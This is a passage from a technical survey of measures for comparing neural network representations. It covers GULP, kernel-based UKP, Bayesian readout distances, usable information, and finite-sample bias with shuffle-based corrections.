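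GULP can also give a large distance between networks that have the same features. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.1, so CCA is low and the GULP distance at $\lambda = 0$ is about 13 out of a possible 14. For GULP this is the correct result, because a linear probe on 100 units can recover only about a tenth of the variance of a typical feature, and probes on the two networks recover largely different parts. The networks are therefore not interchangeable for someone who fits linear probes.

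### How far functional and geometric measures differ

For linear predictors with a penalty on the size of their weights, the distinction between functional and geometric measures mostly disappears, because the Gram matrix and the full set of ridge predictions at any one positive $\lambda$ determine each other. After the usual centring and scaling, CKA equals 1, the Procrustes distance equals 0 and the GULP distance at $\lambda > 0$ equals 0 for exactly the same pairs of networks. For other pairs, the measures differ in how much weak directions count and in whether the result is an angle or a distance. These differences can reverse a ranking, but each also amounts to a choice about which predictor and which tasks matter.

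The opposition between geometry and function is more serious when "function" means what the network itself computes. Harvey and colleagues cite work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues in which recurrent networks of different designs solved the same task with similar dynamics but different representational geometry. GULP wouldn't rate such networks as similar on the basis of their shared function, because it depends on the same Gram matrices.

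Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, point out that CKA, CCA and Procrustes compare how a set of activations sits in the surrounding space, not distances along the surface that the activations form. In their example, a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll have identical distances along the sheet, but differ greatly by Procrustes and CKA. Their own measure compares how strongly each network stretches small input changes in different directions, and by that measure the two sheets are the same.

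A linear probe can recover a point's exact position on the flat sheet, but it can't recover the position along the spiral on the rolled one. The difference that Procrustes and CKA measure therefore matters to anyone restricted to linear probes. A more flexible predictor could unroll the sheet and do equally well on both.

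## Distances built on other kinds of predictor

A linear probe can only add up weighted features, so it can't recover a position along a rolled-up sheet or detect whether two features have the same sign. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur's distance, the Uniform Kernel Prober (UKP), keeps the structure of GULP but replaces the linear probe with *kernel ridge regression*, which can fit curved functions of the features.

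### Kernel ridge regression

A *kernel* $\kappa(u,v)$ is here a measure of how similar two feature vectors $u$ and $v$ are. The Gaussian kernel,

$$\kappa(u,v) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2h}\Big),$$

equals 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $h$ sets how fast it falls. A kernel probe predicts with a function of the form

$$f(u) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\kappa(u, v_i),$$

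where the $v_i$ are the feature vectors of the training inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, this places a bump on each training photograph, and the regression chooses the heights $\alpha_i$. The penalty is $\lambda\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\kappa(v_i,v_j)$, which is large for functions that change abruptly between similar inputs. If $\kappa$ is the plain inner product, then $f(u) = \beta^\top u$ with $\beta = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, the penalty is $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$, and the probe is an ordinary ridge regression.

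On $n$ inputs, let $K_\phi$ be the table of kernel values $\kappa(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j))$. The fitted values are $H_\phi\,y$ with $H_\phi = K_\phi(K_\phi + n\lambda I)^{-1}$, just as for a linear probe, and the distance is

$$d^2 = \operatorname{tr}(H_\phi^2) + \operatorname{tr}(H_\psi^2) - 2\operatorname{tr}(H_\phi H_\psi).$$

This is the sum of the squared entries of $H_\phi - H_\psi$. It is the GULP distance when the kernel is the inner product and the features are centred and scaled as before. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur's proof repeats the step that replaces a maximum with an average, so this formula also overstates the worst-case gap. Harvey and colleagues' interpretation for white tasks also applies here, because it requires only that the fitted values are a fixed matrix times the targets.

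A small example shows how much the kernel can matter. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be two independent yes-or-no properties of a photograph, coded as 1 and −1 and equally common. One network has two units, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Another has three, $u_1$, $u_2$ and their product $u_1u_2$, which is 1 when the two properties agree. Both have total variance 1. At $\lambda = 0.01$ and $h = 1$, the probes recover these shares of each task:

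| Task | Linear probe, two units | Linear probe, three units | Gaussian probe, two units | Gaussian probe, three units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| $u_1u_2$ | 0 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The GULP distance between the networks is 0.97, and the UKP distance is 0.04. A linear probe on two units can't compute their product, but a Gaussian kernel probe can fit it nearly as well as if the network had already computed it.

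The bandwidth has to be chosen carefully, however. At $h = 0.1$, the UKP distance in this example is practically zero, as it would be for any two networks that map the four kinds of photograph to well-separated vectors. Each bump is so narrow that the probe fits a separate value to each kind, which it can do from almost any features. With a very wide bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel is nearly a constant plus a small multiple of the inner product, so the probe is almost linear again if the penalty is suitably reduced.

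### How the kernel sets the invariances

Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur prove that, for $\lambda > 0$, the UKP distance is zero exactly when the two networks have the same kernel value for almost every pair of inputs. The Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between feature vectors, so the UKP distance is zero when one network's features are a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other's. Apart from overall scale, GULP puts the same pairs of networks at distance zero. The more flexible probe can bring other pairs of networks much closer together, as in the example, but it doesn't put any more of them at distance zero.

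UKP depends on the scale of the features because its definition, unlike GULP's, doesn't rescale them first. Doubling every activation has the same effect as dividing $h$ by four, so a user has to put two networks' features on a common scale to compare them at the same effective bandwidth.

The paper also mentions the Laplace kernel, which replaces the squared distance with the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Reordering the units leaves that sum unchanged, but rotating the features usually changes it. For example, the sum for the vectors $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ is 1, and it rises to about 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation. A researcher who thinks individual units are meaningful could use this kernel to make the distance between representations sensitive to rotation.

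Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur's further claim that any transformation the kernel doesn't ignore must change the distance is too strong. If two identical networks undergo the same stretch, they remain identical and the distance between them remains zero.

They also recommend the Gaussian kernel for image tasks in which rotating the picture should not affect the prediction. But the kernel is unchanged by rotations of the feature vectors, which are different from rotations of the picture, and the linear kernel has the same property. To find out whether two networks treat rotated pictures alike, it would make more sense to add rotated copies to the set of inputs, whichever kernel the probe uses.

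### Experiments with the Uniform Kernel Prober

Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur trained 50 fully connected networks on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, which are small images of handwritten digits. The networks had between 1 and 10 layers and five different widths. For each of the 1,225 pairs of networks, they computed several distances between the last hidden layers, using 5,000 test images. They then gave 5,000 images random Gaussian labels, fitted a Gaussian kernel probe on each network, and measured the mean squared difference between the two probes' predictions on 5,000 test images. They computed the rank correlation between each distance and these differences, averaged over ten random labellings.

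At $\lambda = 0.01$ and a bandwidth setting of 0.1, UKP had a clear positive correlation with the measured differences. The correlation was highest when UKP's $\lambda$ matched that of the probes. CCA and linear CKA did considerably worse, and the results for GULP varied with its $\lambda$. The paper plots the correlations without stating their values. Its main text describes UKP's correlation as high, but its appendix describes the correlation in the same setting as moderate.

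The appendix covers four combinations of penalty and bandwidth. UKP also did well at $\lambda = 1$ with a bandwidth of 0.1, where the correlation for CCA was negative. With a bandwidth of 1, no measure behaved consistently at either penalty. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur suggest that more images might help, but they didn't test this. The evidence that UKP predicts differences between kernel probes is therefore good at a bandwidth of 0.1 and weak at a bandwidth of 1.

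CKA with a Gaussian kernel did about as well as UKP, and the two measures were almost linearly related across pairs. So most of the improvement over GULP probably comes from using the same kernel as the probes rather than from the exact form of the distance. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur still prefer UKP because it obeys the triangle inequality, although $\sqrt{1-\text{CKA}}$ does too.

They also compared 35 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 3,000 validation images, $\lambda = 1$ and a bandwidth setting of 10. Hierarchical clustering grouped the 17 ResNets and RegNets, which have related designs, separately from smaller networks such as the MobileNets. They report that UKP separated the families more clearly than GULP or Gaussian CKA.

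This comparison is less convincing than the one on MNIST. The clusters were judged by eye, and grouping networks by their design isn't direct evidence about predictions. GULP was also run only at $\lambda = 1$, a very heavy penalty for layers of these widths, and might have done better at a smaller one.

### Comparing random readouts

GULP and UKP fit both networks' probes to the same task. In *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations*, Heiko Schütt instead assumes that the weights of a linear readout come from a Gaussian distribution that favours no direction. Each network then produces a characteristic distribution of outputs, in which photographs with similar features tend to get similar outputs and photographs with opposite features tend to get opposite ones. Two networks are similar if it is hard to tell which of them a random readout's outputs came from.

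On $n$ inputs, let $K$ be the Gram matrix of the features, without centring. The outputs then have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance proportional to $K$. This distribution is degenerate when there are more inputs than features, so Schütt adds independent noise to each output and fixes the average variance at 1:

$$y \sim \mathcal N\!\Big(0,\; (1-a)\,\frac{nK}{\operatorname{tr} K} + a I\Big).$$

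The number $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variance that is noise.

Schütt compares the two distributions with two distances. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If it equals $t$, the best possible guess about which network produced a given list of outputs is right with probability $(1+t)/2$. The *Jensen–Shannon distance* is the square root of the information, in bits, that one list gives on average about which network produced it. Both distances run from 0 to 1 and obey the triangle inequality. Neither has a closed-form expression for Gaussians, so Schütt estimates them from 10,000 random draws from each distribution.

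For example, suppose the outputs for two photographs have a correlation of 0.9 under one network and −0.9 under the other. The best way to guess which network produced a pair of outputs is to choose the first if the outputs have the same sign and the second if they don't. Without noise, the total variation distance is 0.71, so the guess is right 86% of the time. If half of the variance is noise, the correlations shrink to ±0.45, the distance falls to 0.30, and the guess is right 65% of the time.

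With many photographs, even small differences between networks become easy to detect, and all the distances approach 1. Schütt therefore raises the noise along with the number of images, using

$$a = \frac{bn}{1+bn}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{100},$$

which makes half the variance noise at 100 images and two thirds at 200. He chose $b$ after looking at a few examples. The rule has a simple meaning in terms of ridge regression. If the features have mean zero and total variance 1, the best estimate of the noise-free outputs, given a noisy list $y$, is

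$$K\Big(K + \frac{a}{1-a}I\Big)^{-1}y .$$

This is a ridge fit with $n\lambda = a/(1-a) = bn$, so $\lambda = b$. Schütt's setting therefore corresponds to a ridge penalty of 0.01 for any number of images.

The distance is zero when the two Gram matrices are equal up to scale. Rotating or rescaling the features doesn't change it, but adding a constant vector to all of them does, because Schütt doesn't centre the features. Such shifts don't affect GULP or CKA, which is usually right for an engineer, since a probe with an unpenalised constant term can absorb any shift.

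Schütt applied the Jensen–Shannon distance to layers of three ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16), using 200 everyday photographs from another dataset as inputs. Neighbouring layers were close together, so each network traced a fairly smooth path from input to output, and the middle layers of AlexNet and ResNet-18 followed similar paths. Although the transformer's twelve blocks all have the same design, their representations formed a cluster of five, a second cluster of five, and a final pair, with jumps between these groups.

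In a second experiment, Schütt compared 25 layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 using 100 random samples of images. The total variation and Jensen–Shannon distances had a correlation of 0.9998, so the choice between them hardly matters in practice. He recommends total variation because sampling estimates it more accurately. Both distances broadly agreed with CKA but were larger between layers.

They were also somewhat more stable at larger sample sizes. With 100 images per sample, the median standard deviations across samples were 0.009 for total variation and 0.016 for CKA; with 25 images, these were 0.029 and 0.027. These figures aren't fully comparable, since a measure varies less when its values are close to its maximum. Schütt notes that the spread depends strongly on the size of the distance.

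The 2025 conference version of *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations* adds the distribution of outputs after the readout is fitted to some data, and compares the networks with recordings of human brain activity. It describes the new measures as correlated with, but distinct from, existing ones.

### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the choice of predictor part of the definition of similarity. They start from Xu and colleagues' 2020 distinction between the information a representation contains and the information a given class of predictors can use. An encrypted copy of a label contains everything about the label, but a linear predictor can't use it. For a class $\mathcal V$ of predictors, the *usable information* in a network's features about a target is the lowest average log loss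 that a predictor in $\mathcal V$ can reach without seeing the features, minus the lowest that one can reach with them. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer.

Almudévar and Ortega compare two whole representations by predicting each network's features from the other's. Under a Gaussian model of the errors, the result is the share of variance that the best map in $\mathcal V$ explains. Their score is the smaller of the shares in the two directions, so a representation that contains another doesn't count as equivalent to it.

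A larger class cannot lower the score, because the best map in the smaller class is still available. Networks A and B from earlier, which contain the same two functions at different strengths, score 0.79 if $\mathcal V$ contains only rotations and reflections, 0.80 if it also allows a common rescaling, and 1 if it contains all linear maps. The networks with two and three units score 0.67 under linear maps but 1 if $\mathcal V$ includes multiplication, because the product makes up a third of the second network's variance and no linear map of the other two units predicts it.

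A ridge penalty is a softer restriction. It allows every linear predictor but penalizes those with large weights, which is why GULP at positive $\lambda$ still separates A from B.

Almudévar and Ortega tested these ideas on 58 trained image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers, comparing only networks of the same general type. For fully connected networks, CKA explained 94% of the variation in their score for approximate rotations plus rescaling, and SVCCA explained 65%. They conclude that standard measures like these are proxies for usable information. However, if the rotations are exact and both networks have total variance 1, the score equals $(1 - d_{\text{Proc}}^2/2)^2$. The result therefore mostly shows that CKA and the Procrustes distance agreed on these networks.

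For a specific task, they measure similarity by *stitching*, which feeds the output of one network's early layers through a small trained map into the late layers of another. The score is the combined network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the network that supplied the late layers, again taking the smaller of the two directions. Pairs with high representational similarity nearly always stitched well, but so did many pairs with low representational similarity. The latter result makes sense because a single task needs only part of what the features contain.

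Their theory also states that two representations contain the same information about a task if and only if each stitches perfectly into the other, but the "if" part is false. Suppose each of two networks identifies the class on a random half of the photographs and outputs "unknown" on the rest, with the two halves chosen independently. Swapping one network's output for the other's doesn't change the average loss, so they stitch perfectly in both directions. Yet on half of the photographs, only one of them identifies the class. The error in the proof is inferring equal information from equal losses. GULP avoids this problem by comparing the predictions themselves.

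### Why logistic regression has no comparable formula

Most people who fit a linear classifier use logistic regression, so a version of GULP for it would be useful. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the input $x$ belongs to the class. Logistic regression predicts the probability $\sigma(\beta^\top\phi(x))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and minimises the average log loss plus $\lambda\|\beta\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

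$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X)\,\sigma(\beta^\top\phi(X))\big] + 2\lambda\beta = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X)\eta(X)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the same as in ridge regression. The labels matter only through $\eta$, as Boix-Adserà and colleagues note is also true for squared error. On the left-hand side, $\beta$ is inside a nonlinear function inside an average, so we can't solve for it by inverting a fixed matrix.

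The usual algorithm solves a series of ridge regressions and gives each input the weight $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its current predicted probability. Inputs with $p$ near 0 or 1 get almost no weight. The covariance matrix in each step is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(X)(1-p(X))\,\phi(X)\phi(X)^\top\big],$$

which changes with the task. In GULP, the covariance depends only on the network, and this is what makes it possible to separate the network from the task and average over all tasks at once. In logistic regression the two are mixed together.

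The weights also don't scale linearly with the task. If a single feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the class probability is $(1+c)/2$ when it is 1 and $(1-c)/2$ when it is −1, the logistic weight without a penalty is $\log\frac{1+c}{1-c}$. Doubling $c$ from 0.45 to 0.9 raises this weight from 0.97 to 2.94, whereas it would only double the ridge regression weight. So there is no linear operator whose eigenvalues give the worst task or whose trace gives the average.

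A very heavy penalty is an exception. All the predicted probabilities are then close to one half, where $\sigma(z)$ is nearly the straight line $\tfrac12 + \tfrac z4$. Substituting that line gives

$$\beta \approx 4\,(\Sigma_\phi + 8\lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X)\eta(X),$$

which is four times the ridge solution with penalty $8\lambda$. The GULP distance at $8\lambda$ is then a reasonable guide to how far the classifiers' scores differ. At the lighter penalties that people use in practice, the approximation breaks down, which may be part of the reason why GULP did poorly in the preliminary logistic tests.

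Without a formula, a researcher can still draw random labellings, fit a logistic classifier on each network, and average the disagreement. This takes many fits for each pair of networks and gives no guarantee about the worst task. Schütt's two distances don't solve the problem either, because they describe random readouts rather than classifiers fitted to the same labels. Passing the random outputs through $\sigma$ leaves both distances unchanged, since an invertible function can't make two distributions easier or harder to tell apart.

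### The price of a more flexible predictor

Flexible predictors have the advantage of ignoring differences between representations that a capable user could undo. But a predictor with no restrictions and unlimited data could use any representation that maps different photographs to different vectors, so all such representations would be equivalent, including raw pixels and those of an untrained network. For the comparison to be informative, the researcher has to choose some limit on the predictor.

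GULP has one setting, $\lambda$. UKP also needs a kernel and usually a bandwidth. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur's MNIST results depended heavily on the bandwidth, though they argue that tuning it is unnecessary in exploratory work because the Gaussian kernel has the same invariances at every bandwidth. But those invariances determine only which pairs of representations are at distance zero. Almudévar and Ortega consider the freedom to choose $\mathcal V$ useful, though they acknowledge that training the maps makes the scores sensitive to optimisation noise.

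Using a Gaussian kernel also takes more computation. GULP can work with covariance matrices whose size is the number of features, even for a million inputs. With $n$ inputs, a Gaussian kernel generally requires the full $n \times n$ table, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of $n$. Schütt's method has the same limitation, which in practice restricts it to a few thousand images. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur suggest standard approximations that replace the table with a smaller one, but they leave studying the loss of accuracy to future work.

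UKP's extra flexibility is a disadvantage for someone who plans to fit linear probes. UKP would rate the networks with two and three units as nearly interchangeable, even though one of them is useless to a linear probe for predicting whether the two properties agree. For someone who plans to train a small nonlinear network on the features, GULP would exaggerate the difference. It is usually best to choose the distance whose predictors are most like the one that will use the features.

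Neuroscientists often want to know whether two systems are organised in the same way internally. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) classes CKA, Procrustes and the usable-information account as comparisons of what a decoder can read out, and notes that they were never meant to establish that two systems share a mechanism. A more flexible decoder doesn't help, because it can recover the same information from systems organised very differently.

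## Estimating the distance from a finite sample

The GULP distance involves averages over a distribution of inputs, but a researcher has only a sample from it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues therefore replace each average in the trace formula with an average over the sample. Statisticians call the result a *plug-in estimate*.

### The procedure and its cost

1. Pass $n$ unlabelled inputs through both networks. Store the activations as a table $\Phi$ with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, and a table $\Psi$ with $n$ rows and $\ell$ columns.
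2. Subtract its mean from every column. Then divide each table by a single number, so that its squared entries add up to $n$.
3. Compute $\hat\Sigma_\phi = \Phi^\top\Phi/n$, $\hat\Sigma_\psi = \Psi^\top\Psi/n$ and $\hat\Sigma_{\phi\psi} = \Phi^\top\Psi/n$.
4. Put these three matrices into the trace formula and take the square root.

When there are more features than inputs, using the Gram matrices $K_\phi = \Phi\Phi^\top$ and $K_\psi = \Psi\Psi^\top$ takes less computation. The squared estimate is the sum of the squared entries of $H_\phi - H_\psi$, where $H_\phi = K_\phi(K_\phi + n\lambda I)^{-1}$ and $H_\psi$ is defined in the same way from $K_\psi$. Both methods give the same value when $\lambda > 0$.

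The computation for the covariance route grows in proportion to $n$ and with the cube of the width, while for the Gram route it grows with the cube of $n$. For two layers of 2,048 features and 10,000 inputs, the covariance route takes roughly 140 billion multiplications and the Gram route 2.4 trillion. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur give the computational complexity of GULP as $O(n^3)$, which is true only of the Gram route. The covariance route also needs less memory, because a program can add up the three matrices batch by batch and discard the activations. Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared 66 pairs of ImageNet networks at a range of sample sizes, and did so twice, in 11 minutes on one graphics processor.

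For a Gaussian kernel, Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur suggest two approximations. *Random Fourier features* map each feature vector to a vector of $D$ random cosines, and the inner products of these new vectors approximate the kernel values. The *Nyström method* uses $D$ of the inputs to represent all of them. Either one reduces the computation from $O(n^3)$ to $O(nD^2 + D^3)$, a factor of about 90 for $n = 10{,}000$ and $D = 1{,}000$.

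### The error bounds

The 2022 paper proves that, for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the estimate $\hat d_\lambda$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat d_\lambda^2 - d_\lambda^2\big| \;\le\; \frac{C}{\lambda^3}\sqrt{\frac{\log((k+\ell)/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. So for any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate converges to the true distance, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

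The bound is useless for deciding how many inputs are enough when $\lambda$ is small. With 4,096 features in total, 10,000 inputs, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 34,000 even without the constant, while the squared distance can't exceed 50. Getting the right-hand side down to 50 would take about 4.5 billion inputs. The limit of 50 holds because a squared shrinkage factor $s^2/(s+\lambda)^2$ is never more than $s/(4\lambda)$. The variances in each network add up to 1, so each network contributes at most $1/(4\lambda)$ to the squared distance, and the two together contribute at most $1/(2\lambda)$.

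The bound is this loose because the proof allows for a feature vector that lies entirely in directions with almost no variance, where the inverse matrix is as large as $1/\lambda$. Few inputs have such feature vectors in practice, so the real error should be far smaller than the bound.

The theorem also assumes that no feature vector is longer than 1. The definition sets the *average* squared length to 1, so the two conditions force every feature vector to have length exactly 1, which few layers satisfy. The usable result is a lemma in the appendix, which allows squared lengths up to any number $B$ and replaces $1/\lambda^3$ with $B^3/\lambda^3$. If the longest feature vector has twice the root-mean-square length, $B = 4$ and the bound grows 64-fold. The proof also treats the mean and scale of the features as known, although step 2 estimates them from the sample.

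Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur prove a bound for the kernel version with explicit constants and no dependence on the number of features. If the kernel values never exceed $\kappa$, the error in the squared distance is at most

$$\frac{8\kappa^3}{\lambda^3}\left(\frac{2L}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2L}{n}}\right) + \frac{4\kappa^2}{\lambda^2}\left(\frac 2n + \sqrt{\frac{2L}{n}}\right), \qquad L = \log\frac6\delta .$$

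A Gaussian kernel has $\kappa = 1$, and the ceiling of $1/(2\lambda)$ applies to it too. With 10,000 inputs and $\lambda = 0.01$, the kernel bound is about 256,000 and the ceiling is 50, so the bound fails in the same way. At $\lambda = 1$, the kernel bound is 0.38, just below the ceiling of 0.5, while the 2022 bound, with the constant from its proof and $B = 1$, is about 1.5. The kernel bound is therefore the better of the two, but neither can be used to justify a sample size at the penalties people use.

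### Too few inputs

With no penalty and fewer inputs than features, both probes generally reproduce every list of targets, so the estimated distance is 0 for any two networks, however different. CCA has the same problem on very wide layers. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur note that their Gram formula at $\lambda = 0$ requires invertible Gram matrices, but $H_\phi$ and $H_\psi$ are then both the identity matrix, so the formula always returns 0.

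Having only a few more inputs than features is not enough either. If two unrelated layers have $k$ features each, the true squared distance between them at $\lambda = 0$ is $2k$. In a sample, the features of one layer correlate by chance with those of the other, and the expected overlap is $k^2/(n-1)$. This lowers the squared estimate to about $2k\,(1 - k/(n-1))$.

A positive $\lambda$ reduces the problem, because the probe mostly ignores the weak directions that a small sample measures badly. The next table gives the estimates that random matrix theory predicts for unrelated layers with Gaussian features of equal variance:

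| Inputs | 2,048 and 2,048 features, λ = 0 | 2,048 and 2,048 features, λ = 0.01 | 2,048 and 20 features, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 2.11 | 4.86 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 2.72 | 4.49 |
| 10,000 | 57 | 2.93 | 4.33 |
| Unlimited | 64 | 2.98 | 4.28 |

The last column shows that the estimate can also be too large. Chance inflates the first two terms of the trace formula, the sums of squared shrinkage factors within each network, which raises the distance. It also inflates the overlap, which lowers the distance. The second effect is larger when the two layers are of the same kind, but the first can be larger when one layer has many more usable directions than the other. A researcher who compares a wide network with several others of different widths could therefore rank the distances in the wrong order if the sample is small.

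The bias is probably smaller for real pairs of networks than the table suggests, because trained networks have a lot in common. Two identical networks have no bias, since their estimated distance is 0 at any sample size.

### Measured convergence on ImageNet networks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked the estimate on pairs of ImageNet networks by computing it twice, from two independent samples of images. With 2,000 or more images, the two values differed on average by less than 2% of their sum, or up to about 4% of a single estimate, so the choice of images adds little random variation.

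Such agreement can't reveal bias, because the estimates from both samples have the same bias. In the first column of the table, two samples of 2,000 inputs would both give an estimate of 0, when the true distance is 64. Boix-Adserà and colleagues acknowledge that any error beyond the 2% would be mainly bias, but argue that the bias is small because the estimates from smaller samples approach the estimate from 10,000 images. But the 10,000-image estimate is also biased, and biased estimates from smaller samples would approach it too.

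The bias is likely to matter most at the smallest penalties. At $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, two unrelated layers with 4,096 features of similar variance would have a true distance of about 91, but the estimate from 10,000 images would be about 70. At $\lambda = 0$, the paper omits results for 2,000 images or fewer, citing numerical precision. A likely cause is that the covariance matrices of the wider layers have no inverse at those sample sizes.

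### Recent work on bias in similarity measures

Most of the recent research on this problem concerns CKA. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, trace the bias to the pairs in which an input meets itself. CKA averages over pairs of inputs, and such a pair contributes a product of two squared lengths, which is positive even if the networks are unrelated. For random features with no relation between the networks, the plain estimate of CKA tends to

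$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + n/k)(1 + n/\ell)}}$$

instead of 0. With 4,096 features in each layer, this is 0.29 for 10,000 inputs and 0.95 for 200. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which concerns methods for detecting whether one language model derives from another, points out that an existing method computes CKA from only 200 samples. A standard correction, which Song and colleagues published in 2012, leaves out the self-pairs and largely removes the effect.

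The same correction wouldn't fully work for GULP. The proof of the 2022 bound shows that self-pairs would be the only source of bias if the true covariance matrices were known. But the estimate inverts sample covariance matrices, and the inverse of an unbiased estimate is generally biased. Chun and colleagues make a similar point about CKA, where a ratio of unbiased estimates is still biased.

They also found that CKA is underestimated when a researcher records only some of the units, as neuroscientists must. The size of the error depends on the number of recorded units and on the participation ratio of the full representation. If that ratio is 100 for both systems and the researcher records 100 units from each, a true CKA of 1 is estimated as about 0.5. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) also finds that CKA falls as fewer neurons are sampled. An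 engineer can normally read every unit of a network, so this bias arises only if they drop units to save memory. For GULP, a random subset of units is another representation, and its distances may differ from those of the full layer.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that the bias can change a scientific conclusion. The hypothesis holds that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated an earlier comparison of 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions, where some layers had eight times as many features as there were inputs. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86. It fell to 0.45 after they corrected for chance similarity and for reporting only the best-matching pair of layers. For Procrustes,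 it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. A measure of whether inputs keep the same nearest neighbours hardly changed. They didn't test GULP, but its overlap term is open to the same kind of chance correlation.

### Checks for a user

The correction used by Gröger and colleagues is easy to apply to any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of one network's table, so that each input's features in that network are paired with the features of a random other input in the second network, and compute the measure again. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this 200 times and count only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses the same kind of control with corrected CKA and 25,000 inputs, for layers of 1,024 and 2,048 features, and finds a shuffled CKA of at most 0.00054.

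For GULP, the average over all shuffles has a closed form. Shuffling changes only the overlap term, and the mean squared distance becomes

$$\operatorname{tr}(H_\phi^2) + \operatorname{tr}(H_\psi^2) - \frac{2\,\operatorname{tr}(H_\phi)\operatorname{tr}(H_\psi)}{n-1} .$$

If the measured squared distance is not clearly below this value, the sample provides no evidence that the two networks are related. The complete failure at $\lambda = 0$ is easy to recognise because the measured and shuffled distances are both 0.

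The last term also indicates how many inputs are enough. The trace of $H_\phi$ is the sum of the shrinkage factors, which is at most $1/\lambda$ and at most the number of features. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the trace can't exceed 100, so with 10,000 inputs the chance overlap is at most about 1. At $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ the number of features is the only practical limit, and for two layers of 4,096 features the chance overlap can reach about 1,700 with the same 10,000 inputs. If the chance overlap is a sizeable fraction of the squared distance, the user needs more inputs or a larger $\lambda$.

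It also helps to compute the distance from half of the inputs and then from all of them. For the unrelated layers of 2,048 features at $\lambda = 0$, the squared estimate is 2,418 from 5,000 inputs and 3,257 from 10,000. The bias here is nearly proportional to $1/n$, so adding the difference of 839 to the second estimate gives the true value, 4,096. This extrapolation is unreliable when $n$ is close to the number of features or below it.

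Shuffling assumes that the inputs are independent. If they include several frames from the same video or several photographs of the same object, the user should shuffle each such group as a unit. Anyone who searches many pairs of layers for the closest match should repeat the entire search on the shuffled data, since the smallest of many distances will be low partly by luck.

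## Tests against measured predictions and accuracy

The GULP distance is meant to save the work of fitting probes. It can be tested by fitting them anyway and checking whether networks that are further apart disagree more. Boix-Adserà and colleagues did this with random labels, people's ages and logistic classifiers. They also repeated a set of tests from 2021 that use differences in accuracy instead of disagreement. A larger benchmark has since included GULP among 24 measures.

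Most of the results are *rank correlations* (Spearman's $\rho$), which are 1 if the distance orders the pairs of networks the same way as the measured differences do, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

### Random labels

Boix-Adserà and colleagues used 10,000 images to estimate the GULP, CKA, CCA and PWCCA distances between every pair of 37 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet (666 pairs). They then drew 5,000 images, gave each a random label from a standard Gaussian distribution, and fitted a ridge probe to these labels on every network. For each pair, they averaged the squared difference between the two probes' predictions over 3,000 test images. They did this ten times. For every ridge penalty $\lambda$ they used in the probes, the GULP distance with the same $\lambda$ had the highest rank correlation with the measured differences.

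This sounds like strong evidence, but most of it follows from algebra. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training images and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their labels. The two probes' predictions for a new image $x$ differ by

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(k_\phi(x,x_i)-k_\psi(x,x_i)\big)\,y_i ,$$

where $k_\phi$ and $k_\psi$ are the kernels from the kernel formula. Now square this and average over the labels. The labels are independent with mean zero, so the products of two different labels average to zero, and each $y_i^2$ averages to 1. This leaves

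$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(k_\phi(x,x_i)-k_\psi(x,x_i)\big)^2 .$$

Averaging over the images as well makes each of the $n$ terms in the sum equal to the squared GULP distance. The expected squared prediction gap is therefore about $d_\lambda^2/n$, as it is for white tasks on the training images.

The relation is approximate on new images because the probes use the covariance matrices of the training images, not the whole distribution, but GULP with the matching $\lambda$ still had to perform best, apart from sampling error. The experiment is a useful check on the code and on whether 10,000 images are enough to rank the pairs. It also shows that CKA, CCA and PWCCA rank the pairs differently. But it gives no evidence about real tasks, and neither do the MNIST tests of the Uniform Kernel Prober, which also used random Gaussian labels.

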